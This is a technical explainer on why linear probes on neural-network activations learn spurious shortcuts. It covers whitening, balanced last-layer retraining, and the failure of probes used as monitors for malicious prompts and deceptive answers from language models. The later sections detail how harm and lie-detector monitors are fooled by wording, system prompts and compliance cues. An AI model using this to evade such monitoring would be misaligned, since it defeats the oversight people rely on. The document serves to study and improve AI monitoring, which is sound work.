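# Restricting probes to interpretable directions as a defence against spurious shortcuts

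## Probes, shortcuts and distribution shift

A probe is a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that predicts a property of an input, such as whether a request is harmful, from the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing that input. Because it reuses the network's own computation, a probe requires almost no extra computation, which makes it attractive for monitoring language models in use. But probes that score well on data resembling their training data are sometimes unreliable on other data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, attribute this to spurious correlations, which are patterns that match the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

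One proposed defence against shortcuts is to discard most of the network's internal information and train the probe only on the parts a person can understand. The hope is that a feature like "mentions of weapons" will be more reliable when the data changes than an unnamed mixture of thousands of numbers.

### Activations, directions and linear probes

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers called activations, which can be written as a vector *h*. In a language model of moderate size, *h* has several thousand entries. A direction is another vector *w* in the same space. Projecting *h* onto *w* means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products, which gives a single number, *w·h*. If a network represents a property along *w*, then *w·h* is higher for inputs that have the property than for inputs that lack it.

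A linear probe consists of one direction and an offset *b*. The usual recipe is logistic regression, which turns the projection into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b* to make the following quantity small over *n* examples, each with a label *y* of +1 or −1:

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + τ‖w‖²

The sum penalizes the probe's mistakes, and penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The last term keeps the weights small, with τ controlling how strongly. The network itself stays fixed. A dense probe can put weight on every entry of *h*, while a sparse probe uses only a small number *k* of features.

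Suppose a probe must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, and the activations have two entries. The bird entry is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The background entry is 5 for water and −5 for land. Let the probe have weight 1 on the bird entry, weight 0.5 on the background entry, and *b* = 0. A waterbird on water scores 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, which σ converts to a probability of 0.97 that the bird is a waterbird. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, which gives a probability of 0.18, so the probe classifies it as a landbird. Weights of 3.5 on the bird entry and 0 on the background entry would give 0.97 for both photographs. The activations contain enough information to classify both correctly, so the error comes from the weights.

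The background entry is deliberately larger. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) study a very similar toy model in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* and find that ordinary fitting favours directions along which the activations vary most.

Probes were used to study networks before they were used as monitors. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the linear probe to Alain and Bengio, who fitted linear classifiers to the activations of two image networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of later studies that used probes to find out whether a layer's activations contained information about features such as syntactic categories or sentence length. For that purpose, testing a probe on more data of the same kind seems a natural check, but a monitor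 has to work on inputs nobody collected in advance.

### Waterbirds

The bird example has a real counterpart, which became a standard benchmark. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either ocean and lake or two kinds of forest. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. That gives four groups of very unequal size. These are the counts in Holstege and colleagues (published figures for the two large groups differ by a dozen images):

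| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,486 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,069 |

The background here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training distribution but not in others. A distribution is the source of the examples, including which inputs appear, how often, and with which labels. The bird is the core feature, which predicts the label in both the training distribution and the new one. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues put each type of bird on land and on water equally often, so a classifier that uses only the background is right half the time. Such a test set is called out of distribution (OOD).

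Average accuracy can hide the failure. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups in their average by each group's share of the training data, and waterbirds on land make up only 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%. A classifier could get every waterbird on land wrong and still average almost 99%. So they also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. A standard image network trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.3% on the test images but got 60.0% on its worst group.

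To measure worst-group accuracy, researchers must already know what the shortcut is so that they can sort the images into groups. This is easy on Waterbirds because its designers built the shortcut into the dataset.

In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether a network misled by backgrounds fails to represent the bird properly or represents it but gives the background too much weight. They trained a network on Waterbirds, froze everything except the last linear layer, and refitted that layer on a small set of images in which all four combinations of bird type and background were equally common. The refitted layer is in effect a dense linear probe. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The activations therefore already represented the bird in a form a linear classifier could use, but the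 original last layer gave the background too much weight.

Average accuracy, weighted as before, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Some drop is expected, because a classifier that ignores the background loses a cue that helps where the correlation holds.

Papers on language models more often report AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The two-entry probe shows how AUROC differs from accuracy. Given one image from each group, it scores the waterbirds 3.5 (on water) and −1.5 (on land), and the landbirds 1.5 (on water) and −3.5 (on land). It ranks three of the four waterbird-landbird pairs correctly and misranks only the pair in which both backgrounds are misleading, so its AUROC on balanced data is 0.75, although its accuracy is 50%. On data with the training proportions, its AUROC is 0.9975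 and its accuracy is 95%.

AUROC also doesn't depend on the cut-off, so a drop in AUROC is not interchangeable with a drop in accuracy. If a shift lowers every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but accuracy at the old cut-off may fall sharply.

### Noise, shortcuts and core features

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of Google DeepMind's interpretability team described three kinds of things a probe can learn from its training set. Their task was to detect harmful intent in prompts, using harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets.

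Noise is any pattern that predicts the label only in the particular sample. With thousands of activation entries and a few thousand prompts, some combination of entries will match the labels by chance. The question mark was a shortcut in this dataset. The Alpaca prompts included questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions, so punctuation distinguished the two sets. The probe was meant to detect the core feature, which was the user's intent to do harm.

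The standard safeguard in machine learning is to shuffle the labelled data, set part of it aside, and test on that part. This catches noise, because a coincidence in the training prompts is absent from the held-out ones, and the score drops. It can't catch the question mark shortcut, because the held-out prompts come from the same two collections, and question marks go with harmless prompts there too. A probe that had learned only punctuation would still score well. Similarly, the background in Waterbirds matches the bird in about 95% of the training images and of any new images made the same way, so the score of a classifier that relied on the background would change only if that percentage changed.

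More data of the same kind doesn't help either, because it reduces the noise but leaves the shortcut in place. Tuning has the same problem, since researchers usually set τ, or choose among several probes, by the score on held-out data from the training distribution. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran into this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a large comparison of probing methods. In most of their tests they chose the method by its score on held-out data. Under distribution shift they compared two fixed methods instead, because the held-out data no longer resembled the test data.

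A classifier can also rely on noise and shortcuts together. The image network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. A plausible reading is that it used the background to classify most images and memorised the exceptions. Holstege and colleagues describe this mechanism in a toy model, where the probe uses the shortcut for the majority and noise entries to fit the remaining examples. Perfect training accuracy on the rare group is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned the core feature.

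Whether a pattern counts as a shortcut depends on what data the probe will be used on. One dataset used by Kantamneni and colleagues pairs human writing with text from ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT texts end in a full stop more often. If every future text came through the same pipeline, the full stop would be good evidence, but it becomes a shortcut once someone wants to use the probe on other text.

### Interpretable directions

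A single entry of *h* seldom has a clear meaning, so the parts a person can understand have to come from somewhere else. One source is a dictionary, a large set of directions whose sparse combinations approximate the activations. If these directions are the columns of a matrix *D*, then *h* ≈ *Dz*, where *z* lists how much of each direction is present and most entries of *z* are zero. A dictionary usually has many more directions than *h* has entries, which leaves room for many specific features, though any one input uses only a handful. Barez and colleagues trace the idea of such a dictionary to work on sparse coding in the 1990s.

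A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a neural network that learns such a dictionary. An encoder computes the strengths and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

z = ReLU(Eh + a)

ĥ = Dz + c

ReLU, one common choice among several, replaces negative numbers with zero. Training uses no labels and adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the offsets *a* and *c* to bring ĥ close to *h* while keeping few entries of *z* active. Each entry of *z* is called a latent. One SAE used by Kantamneni and colleagues has about 131,000 latents, of which 114 are active on average. Researchers typically show a language model the texts on which a latent is most active and have the model describe what the latent stands for. The description can be wrong. Because ĥ never matches *h* exactly, a probe on latents also works from a slightly incomplete copy of the activations.

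A concept bottleneck model uses concepts that people have named in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as *f(g(x))*, where *g* predicts the concepts from the input *x* and *f* predicts the label from those concepts alone. In one of their tasks, *g* scores ten clinical signs in a knee x-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and *f* predicts the grade of arthritis from those scores. In another, *g* predicts 112 bird attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and *f* uses them to identify one of 200 species. The training data must include labels for the concepts as well as for the final answer.

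### What would count as success

Smith and colleagues initially expected a sparse probe on SAE latents to be more robust than a dense one. They assumed harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger or violence, each with its own latent or small cluster of latents. If so, a probe limited to a few latents would find those, while a dense probe could also pick up subtler correlates. Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar hypothesis about probing in difficult conditions generally.

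Restricting a probe to interpretable directions does not by itself keep out shortcuts, because a shortcut can be interpretable. In Kantamneni and colleagues' data on human and machine writing, one latent that responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation separates the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82. This latent is a shortcut, even though it is about as interpretable as a latent can be. To keep it out, someone has to inspect it and reject it, or the limit on the number of directions has to exclude it.

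In a discussion of Smith and colleagues' results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks distinguished between forcing a probe to use few latents and having people approve or strike out latents by their meaning. He had more faith in the second. The hypothesis is that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. Marks also argued that this is hardly about SAEs, since it could be false even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly.

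To compare the two kinds of probe, researchers fit a dense probe and one confined to interpretable directions on the same labelled examples from one distribution, then score both on fresh data from that distribution and on data from a shifted one. The confined probe can lose less accuracy under the shift and still be less accurate on the shifted data. For example, if the dense probe falls from 95% to 80% and the confined one from 78% to 76%, the confined probe loses far less but is still the worse monitor in the new setting. Even random guessing loses no accuracy under a shift. A small loss might be of theoretical interest, but the final accuracy matters more to someone choosing a monitor.

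A fair comparison also requires equal data for both probes. Kirichenko and colleagues got their 92.9% by refitting a dense classifier on balanced images, without using interpretability. If only the confined probe had balanced data, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the restriction. Choosing the directions by testing them on labelled examples from the new distribution causes the same problem, because it gives the confined probe information that the dense one never had.

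## Why an unrestricted linear probe leans on shortcuts

The lopsided training set only partly explains why a dense probe on Waterbirds gives the background too much weight. Even in that set, the bird predicts the label better than the background does, so a probe could make fewer mistakes by using the bird. The rest of the explanation is how logistic regression selects among the many probes that fit the training data, which Holstege and colleagues derive from the standard fitting formula in a few steps.

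### The max-margin limit

We assume the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear probe classifies every training example correctly. This is common when the activations have thousands of entries and there are only a few thousand examples. To keep the formulas short, we also assume that every entry of *h* averages zero over the training set, and we omit the offset *b*.

An example's margin is y(w·h), its score multiplied by its label. The margin is positive when the probe is right, and the example's loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), shrinks as the margin grows. On separable data, a probe that is right everywhere can always lower its loss by doubling all its weights, and only the penalty τ‖w‖² stops the growth. With a tiny τ the weights become very large. Because the loss falls roughly exponentially with the margin, almost all the remaining loss then comes from the examples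 with the smallest margins. The best direction for *w* is the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given length of *w*. Put the other way round, it is the direction of the shortest *w* that gives every example a margin of at least 1:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·hᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

The solution is the max-margin classifier. Gradient descent with no penalty at all tends towards the same direction on separable data.

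The next step is to find out which directions a short *w* can use. Let u₁, u₂, … be the principal components (PCs) of the training activations, the orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most, in order of variance, and let λₖ be the variance along uₖ. Dividing the projection on each PC by its standard deviation gives the whitened coordinates, which are uncorrelated and all have variance 1:

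tₖ = (uₖ·h) / √λₖ

In these coordinates the same probe has weights vₖ = √λₖ (uₖ·w), and its score is w·h = Σ vₖtₖ. So vₖ measures how much the score moves when the activations move by one standard deviation along the k-th PC. Rewriting the length of *w* in terms of these weights gives

‖w‖² = Σ vₖ² / λₖ

The formula divides each squared weight by the variance of its direction. If one PC has a variance of 25 and another a variance of 1, moving the score by a given amount along the first adds 1/25 as much to ‖w‖² as moving it along the second. Among probes that separate the training data, the formula therefore favours those that use high-variance directions, even when other directions would separate the classes more widely in whitened coordinates.

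Most people who train probes keep τ fixed, and their data may not be separable. The same substitution works on the ordinary loss:

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(v·tᵢ))) + τ Σ vₖ² / λₖ

The penalty again falls hardest on low-variance directions. This holds for any inputs a probe might have, including the latents of a dictionary.

The fixed-penalty version matters because, in practice, training can end far from the max-margin limit. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, retrained the last layers of image and text networks by gradient descent without a penalty. After ten times the usual number of steps, the weights still had not reached the max-margin direction. The smallest margin in a group was also a poor predictor of accuracy on that group, with correlations from −0.14 to 0.53 across four datasets. The max-margin classifier is best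 treated as a limiting case that simplifies the algebra.

### Why tuning the penalty does not help

A natural response is to choose τ more carefully. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse linear regression with the same kind of penalty. In their model, the label depends only on the core feature and random error, and the shortcut is correlated with the core feature. To measure reliance on the shortcut, they replace an example's core feature with one from an unrelated example, leave the shortcut in place, and calculate how much the model's output still varies with the original label.

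With no penalty and more examples than dimensions, this reliance is zero on average. It rises as the penalty grows, then falls when the penalty is strong enough to push the model's outputs close to zero. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough data, the penalty with the lowest loss on the training distribution lies in the range where reliance is still rising. Choosing τ by its score on held-out data from that distribution therefore leaves the model using the shortcut.

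Their upper bound on reliance on the shortcut also grows with the shortcut's largest variance, in line with the argument for probes. They checked this on photographs of boats and trucks by partly equalising the variances of the background pixels before fitting. More equalising made the model rely less on the background, but also made it predict worse on data like its training data.

Setting the penalty to zero does not generally prevent reliance on shortcuts. On separable data, logistic regression without a penalty converges to the max-margin classifier. Bombari and Mondelli also show that a very wide model with random nonlinear features and no penalty behaves like linear regression with a penalty.

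### A core feature, a shortcut and noise

The preference for high-variance directions does not yet explain how a probe can rely on the background and still get every training example right. For that, researchers use a synthetic model that goes back to Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. In the version that Holstege and colleagues use, each example has three parts:

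- a core feature, equal to the label (1 or −1) plus a little random spread;
- a shortcut, equal to γ times an attribute that is also 1 or −1, plus spread, where the attribute agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples and in half of the test examples;
- many noise dimensions, which have nothing to do with the label or the attribute.

In the simulation, γ is 5, so the shortcut varies far more than the core feature. The shortcut contradicts the label in about one in ten examples.

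Memorising the exceptions can take less weight than using the core feature, as a small calculation with the bird example shows. The bird entry is 1 or −1, and the background entry is 5 or −5. There are 100 training photographs, 50 of each type of bird, and the background matches the bird in 90 of them. Each photograph also has noise of squared length 100, at right angles to the noise of every other photograph.

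A probe that uses only the bird needs a weight of 1 to give every photograph a margin of 1, so its ‖w‖² is 1. A probe that uses the background instead needs a weight of 0.2 to give the 90 matching photographs the same margin, which adds 0.04 to ‖w‖². The ten exceptions then have a margin of −1, and weights on the noise must raise each of these margins by 2. This adds 2²/100 = 0.04 per photograph, or 0.4 for all ten. The total is 0.44, less than half the ‖w‖² of the bird probe.

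In the shortest *w* of all, the bird moves the score by 0.28, the background moves it by 0.56, and the noise supplies the rest of the margin on each training photograph. This probe classifies all 100 training photographs correctly. On new photographs, whose noise is unrelated to the training noise, the margin is 0.83 when the background matches the bird and −0.28 when it does not, so the probe gets every new exception wrong.

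In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed the same effect in a trained linear model. Their training set had 1,000 examples with 300 dimensions, including a core feature that always equalled the label and a shortcut, ten times as large, that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The model reached 100% accuracy in training. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, worse than guessing, even after 50,000 passes through the training set. It got about 90% of the test examples right when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% when it didn't.

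The proof builds the noise weights by adding up the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by that exception's label. An exception's overlap with its own noise vector grows in proportion to the number of dimensions *d*, while its overlap with another example's noise vector is random and grows only like √d. With enough dimensions, the weights can therefore memorise the exceptions while barely changing the other predictions. The theorem requires the exceptions to be under a tenth of the data, the dimensions to be numerous relative to the exceptions, and the shortcut to be large enough. It does not require more dimensions than examples, so following the usual advice to collect more examples than there are weights is not a sufficient safeguard.

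Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, fitted the probe with and without noise dimensions, again with γ at 5 and 90% agreement, and found that it failed only when they were included. In both cases, the probe learned the shortcut first. Without noise dimensions, it misclassified the exceptions until training shifted weight to the core feature, and the finished probe classified new exceptions correctly too. With noise dimensions, the probe used them to fit the exceptions, so the training loss went to zero and no errors remained to shift weight to the core feature.

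In these examples the core feature predicts the label perfectly or almost perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues analysed the case where the core feature is noisier than the shortcut. A probe that uses the core feature must memorise a fixed fraction of all the training examples, while a probe that uses the shortcut must memorise only the examples where the shortcut fails. If those are rare enough, the shortcut again gives the shorter *w*.

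### Whitening

If unequal variances cause the trouble, one remedy is to equalise them by whitening the activations before fitting the probe. The quantity to minimise then becomes Σvₖ², so no direction has an advantage because of its variance. Whitening uses only the activations, so it requires no shortcut labels, or even knowledge that a shortcut exists.

It is stronger than standardisation, the common practice of dividing each entry of *h* by its standard deviation. Standardising leaves the correlations between entries in place, so a group of entries that rise and fall together still forms a high-variance direction.

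Whitening can also be understood in terms of margins, since Holstege and colleagues show that Σvₖ² is, up to a constant, the average squared margin on the training set. A whitened max-margin probe therefore minimises this average while keeping every margin at 1 or more. A probe that relies on the shortcut tends to have large margins on examples that match the shortcut and small ones on exceptions, which raises the average. In Puli and colleagues' model, with fewer dimensions than examples, only the core feature can give every example the same margin. The whitened probe therefore gives a weight of exactly 1 to the core feature and 0 to everything else, whereas the ordinary fit did worse than guessing.

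When there are more noise dimensions than examples, a probe can also equalise the margins by memorising the examples. This applies to the 100 photographs above, where every training photograph already has a margin of exactly 1. Whitening them would produce the same faulty probe.

Holstege and colleagues have a theorem for this case too. It covers the max-margin probe fitted after whitening, with equally many examples of each label, as the numbers of examples and noise dimensions both grow and their ratio settles at some ψ above 1. The typical length of the noise stays fixed as the data grow, so memorising a constant share of the examples takes more and more weight. Let s² be the variance of the spread in the core feature and in the attribute behind the shortcut, and ρ the training correlation between attribute and label. The weights, converted back to the original coordinates, approach

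core weight = (1 + s² − ρ²) / ((1 + s²)² − ρ²)

shortcut weight = ρs² / (γ((1 + s²)² − ρ²))

In the simulation, s² is 0.01 and γ is 5. Agreement in 90% of examples gives a correlation of ρ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The denominator (1 + s²)² − ρ² is 1.0201 − 0.64 = 0.3801. The core weight is 0.37/0.3801, or about 0.97, and the shortcut weight is 0.008/(5 × 0.3801), or about 0.004. Since the shortcut is five times as large as its attribute, it moves the score by about 0.02. A new exception has an average margin of about 0.95, compared with 0.99 for a matching example.

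1,000 examples are not enough to reach those limits. The noise in the simulation has a squared length of about 400. With that value and two noise dimensions per example, the formula behind the proof gives a core weight of roughly 0.64 and a shortcut that still moves the score by 0.28. This is much better than an ordinary fit that follows the shortcut, but not close to 0.97 and 0.02.

Whitening also works badly when there are about as many noise dimensions as examples. Some directions then have almost no variance in the training sample, and whitening inflates them enormously. By the theorem, noise adds a standard deviation of about 0.10 to the score of a new example when there are two noise dimensions per example, but 0.99 when there are 1.01, which is enough to swamp the core feature. Holstege and colleagues avoid this by correcting each estimated variance separately for sampling error. With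 that correction, the whitened probe classified nearly all test examples correctly, including the exceptions, when there were fewer noise dimensions than examples. When there were more, it was still much more accurate than the ordinary probe.

On real data, whitening helps more on some benchmarks than on others. Holstege and colleagues fitted probes to the final-layer activations of networks trained on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from non-blond hair, and gender is the shortcut. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences relate, and negation words are a shortcut to the answer "contradiction". On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation. Standardisation, a routine step in many analyses, was therefore about ten points worse than no preprocessing.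 Whitening also gave a significant improvement on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Newer networks gave similar results, except that standardisation did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

On the original activations, the ordinary probes relied on the directions with the largest variance, while the whitened probes relied on directions with much less variance. The same was true on MultiNLI, where whitening brought no benefit.

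### Retraining on balanced data

The older remedy changes the examples and leaves the activations alone. In the 100 photographs, relying on the background gives a short *w* because the probe has to memorise only ten exceptions. If 80 of the 90 matching photographs are deleted, the background matches the label in exactly half of those left, and the shortest *w* puts no weight on it.

In the max-margin limit, giving the exceptions more weight in the loss is not equivalent to training on a balanced subset. Each example must have a margin of at least 1, and counting it ten times doesn't change that constraint. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found that a wide network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data misclassified 15.1% of its worst group. With reweighting on the full data, the lowest worst-group error was 25.6%, from a very small network, while wide networks had errors above 60%.

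Kirichenko and colleagues applied this idea to the last layer alone in their Waterbirds retraining experiment. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), averages the weights learned from ten random balanced subsets of the held-out data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the shortcut is mentions of groups such as women or Muslims, it rose from 55.6% to 70.1%. These scores were within about three points of those of Group DRO, a leading method that gives extra weight during training to the group the model does worst on and needs the shortcut labelled on every training example.

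DFR can only reweight features that the network represents. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with composite images that had a handwritten digit on top and a harder picture below. A linear classifier could still recover the harder picture from the activations when the digit agreed with the label in up to 99% of training images. Recovery failed when the digit always agreed with the label and the harder picture was a photograph of a car or truck.

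Hill and colleagues varied the group balance of the original training data and the retraining data separately, and found that retraining the last layer helped substantially only when the retraining data was better balanced. With equal balance and no adjustment for class sizes, retraining did no better than ordinary training on any of four benchmarks. MultiNLI is a partial exception, since worst-group accuracy there fell as the groups approached equal size. Several earlier studies had found that retraining helped even without balancing the groups, which suggested that retraining was useful in itself. Hill and colleagues conclude that DFR's performance is probably the upper limit for retraining methods that don't use group labels.

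Balanced retraining doesn't always remove the shortcut, either. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to medical data and found that it could raise worst-group accuracy but remained susceptible to spurious correlations. Holstege and colleagues found that whitening the activations before applying DFR to Waterbirds improved worst-group accuracy further and made the probe rely much less on high-variance directions, which suggests that balancing alone had left some of the bias in place.

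In practice, the remedies differ mainly in what someone has to label. To use DFR, someone has to mark the shortcut on every held-out example, which means knowing what the shortcut is. Two other methods that Holstege and colleagues tested require less labelling. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) gives more weight to held-out examples the network gets wrong, on the assumption that many of them are exceptions to the shortcut. NeuronTune removes activation entries that tend to be large when the network is wrong.

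| Remedy | What it changes | Shortcut labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening | The variance of each direction | None |
| DFR | Which examples the probe trains on | All held-out examples |
| AFR | How much each example counts | The held-out examples used to choose settings |
| NeuronTune | Which activation entries the probe can use | None |

All four still need labels for the property the probe is meant to detect. Whitening can be combined with any of the others, but it helped mainly on Waterbirds. On CelebA and MultiNLI it did not significantly change worst-group accuracy, except for a loss of 0.8 points with NeuronTune on MultiNLI.

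None of these methods requires interpretable directions. The baselines for a probe restricted to such directions therefore have to include a plain dense probe, a whitened one and, where shortcut labels exist, a balanced one.

### When the bias helps

The high-variance direction need not be the shortcut. If we swap the scales in the 100 photographs, so that the bird entry is 5 or −5 and the background entry is 1 or −1, the shortest *w* lets the bird move the score by 0.94 and the background by only 0.02. New exceptions then get a margin of 0.92, up from −0.28 before the swap. The training set still has ten exceptions, but the bias towards high variance now favours the core feature.

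In such a case, whitening removes a useful preference for high-variance directions. It also scales up low-variance directions, which may be mostly noise. Holstege and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it assumes high-variance features are the spurious ones. They suggest that MultiNLI breaks this assumption, because negation words may not have especially high variance and may be needed to judge how two sentences relate. They also cite earlier work in which whitening hurt generalisation by discarding information about variances.

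Choosing between a plain and a whitened probe therefore requires some idea of whether the core feature or the shortcut varies more. The variances alone don't show which feature is the shortcut, and a held-out score from the training distribution is a poor guide.

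## How unrestricted probes on language models hold up on new data

Unlike Waterbirds, the datasets used for language model probes have no deliberately planted shortcuts, so researchers usually see a probe fail before they look for the reason. The reason matters because restricting a probe to chosen directions can fix only one kind of failure, reliance on a shortcut.

### Why a probe can fail

A probe may fail on new data because the information it needs is missing. The network may not represent the property on the new inputs, or averaging the activations over a long text may have obscured it. Even if the information is present, the probe may rely on another direction that matched the label only in the training data. The label may also change meaning between datasets, so that the new labels mark something other than what the probe learned to detect.

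Restricting a probe to interpretable directions can help only when the model's activations contain the relevant information and training found the wrong direction. It also can't resolve ambiguity about what a label should mean.

Researchers can check whether the information is present by training a second probe on labelled examples from the new distribution. Yoo and Skapars did this before trying to choose better directions. Their deception probe, trained on role-play scenarios, had AUROCs of 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606 on three other datasets, while probes trained on those datasets reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The first probe had apparently used the wrong direction. But this check can mislead, because the second probe may have learned a shortcut in the new data.

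### Malicious prompts

Some of the worst results come from probes for malicious prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines, close relatives of the max-margin classifier, on the activations of seven language models at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each prompt. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Every probe was at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

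On new collections, the probes caught between 0% and 31% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench. They correctly passed 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. Probes on larger models were no more reliable. With Llama 3.1 70B and ForbiddenQuestions, the probe caught 0.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench.

A different cut-off would not have fixed the worst of these probes. With Gemma 3 27B and ForbiddenQuestions, the probe flagged about 10% of the Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench prompts. Any cut-off low enough to catch even one HarmBench prompt would therefore flag at least that share of the Dolly prompts.

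To find out what such probes learn, Wang and colleagues trained new ones on four collections of malicious prompts and had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased harmless rewrites from two of the collections to change their sentence patterns, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also responded to vocabulary, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

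This may explain the near-zero scores on HarmBench, although the experiments don't test it directly. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while HarmBench prompts are instructions, like many of Alpaca's. A probe that had learned to associate questions with malice would miss almost all of HarmBench. In Smith and colleagues' data, questions were associated with harmless prompts instead.

A classifier that only counted words and short phrases also scored between 84% and 100% on held-out data. This is weaker evidence than the rewrites because it shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the probes used it.

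When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were malicious, each correctly classified at least 96% of the malicious prompts and 99.8% of the harmless ones. The probes therefore most likely failed because their direction was badly chosen. This isn't certain, because a model asked to classify a prompt may do computation that it doesn't do when it simply reads the prompt. Changing the layer or the type of classifier did not solve the problem.

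### Lie detectors

Much of the work on deception probes builds on a 2025 probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They put simple factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, then fitted a logistic regression to the activations on the statements. They chose a cut-off meant to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chatbot answers, and reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses.

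In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt this probe and found that the released code set the cut-off from individual token scores, pooled over all the answers, instead of from one average score per answer as the paper described. With the cut-off corrected, the share of deceptive role-play responses that the probe caught fell from 96% to 73.2%. The probe's direction had not changed, so shortcuts did not cause this part of the drop.

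However, the training set has an obvious shortcut. The paired honest and deceptive examples contain the same statement and differ only in the instruction before it. A probe can get a perfect training score by detecting the instruction, or the model's readiness to follow it, without representing whether the statement is true.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for this in eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. They first had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. Most probes separated the true answers from the false ones well. But each type of answer came with its own system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), so the system prompt alone gave away the label. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers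 after the character's prompt, the AUROC of the Goldowsky-Dill probe, averaged over 15 characters, fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

They then built three tests in which the truth conflicts with a suspected shortcut. In the compliance test, the model must give its answer to "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, and the wrong answer, 11, in square ones. The AUROC should be near 1 for a probe that detects truth and near 0 for one that detects obedience. Eight of the nine probe versions scored between 0.03 and 0.39. The ninth scored 0.956, but it was unreliable in general and ranked every pair the wrong way round in another test.

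The likelihood test uses earlier rounds of a quiz that rewards wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer the more probable continuation. In the persona-belief test, the model plays a character who privately believes something false but may or may not say so. These are the AUROCs for the Goldowsky-Dill probe and for a new one that von Klinski and colleagues designed:

| Test | Goldowsky-Dill probe | New probe |
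|---|---|---|
| Characters, each answer after its own prompt | 0.862 | 0.980 |
| Characters, both answers after the same prompt | 0.438 | 0.976 |
| Truth against likelihood | 0.399 | 1.000 |
| Truth against the character's belief | 0.747 | 1.000 |
| Truth against compliance | 0.170 | 1.000 |

The new probe is also dense and linear. It differs mainly in its training data, which include yes-or-no questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer. The true answer to these questions goes against the prompt and is also unlikely. Perfect scores on the tests for likelihood and compliance are expected because the training data target those shortcuts. The result on the characters is more impressive because the training data contain none. It also shows that the information was present in a linear form all along.

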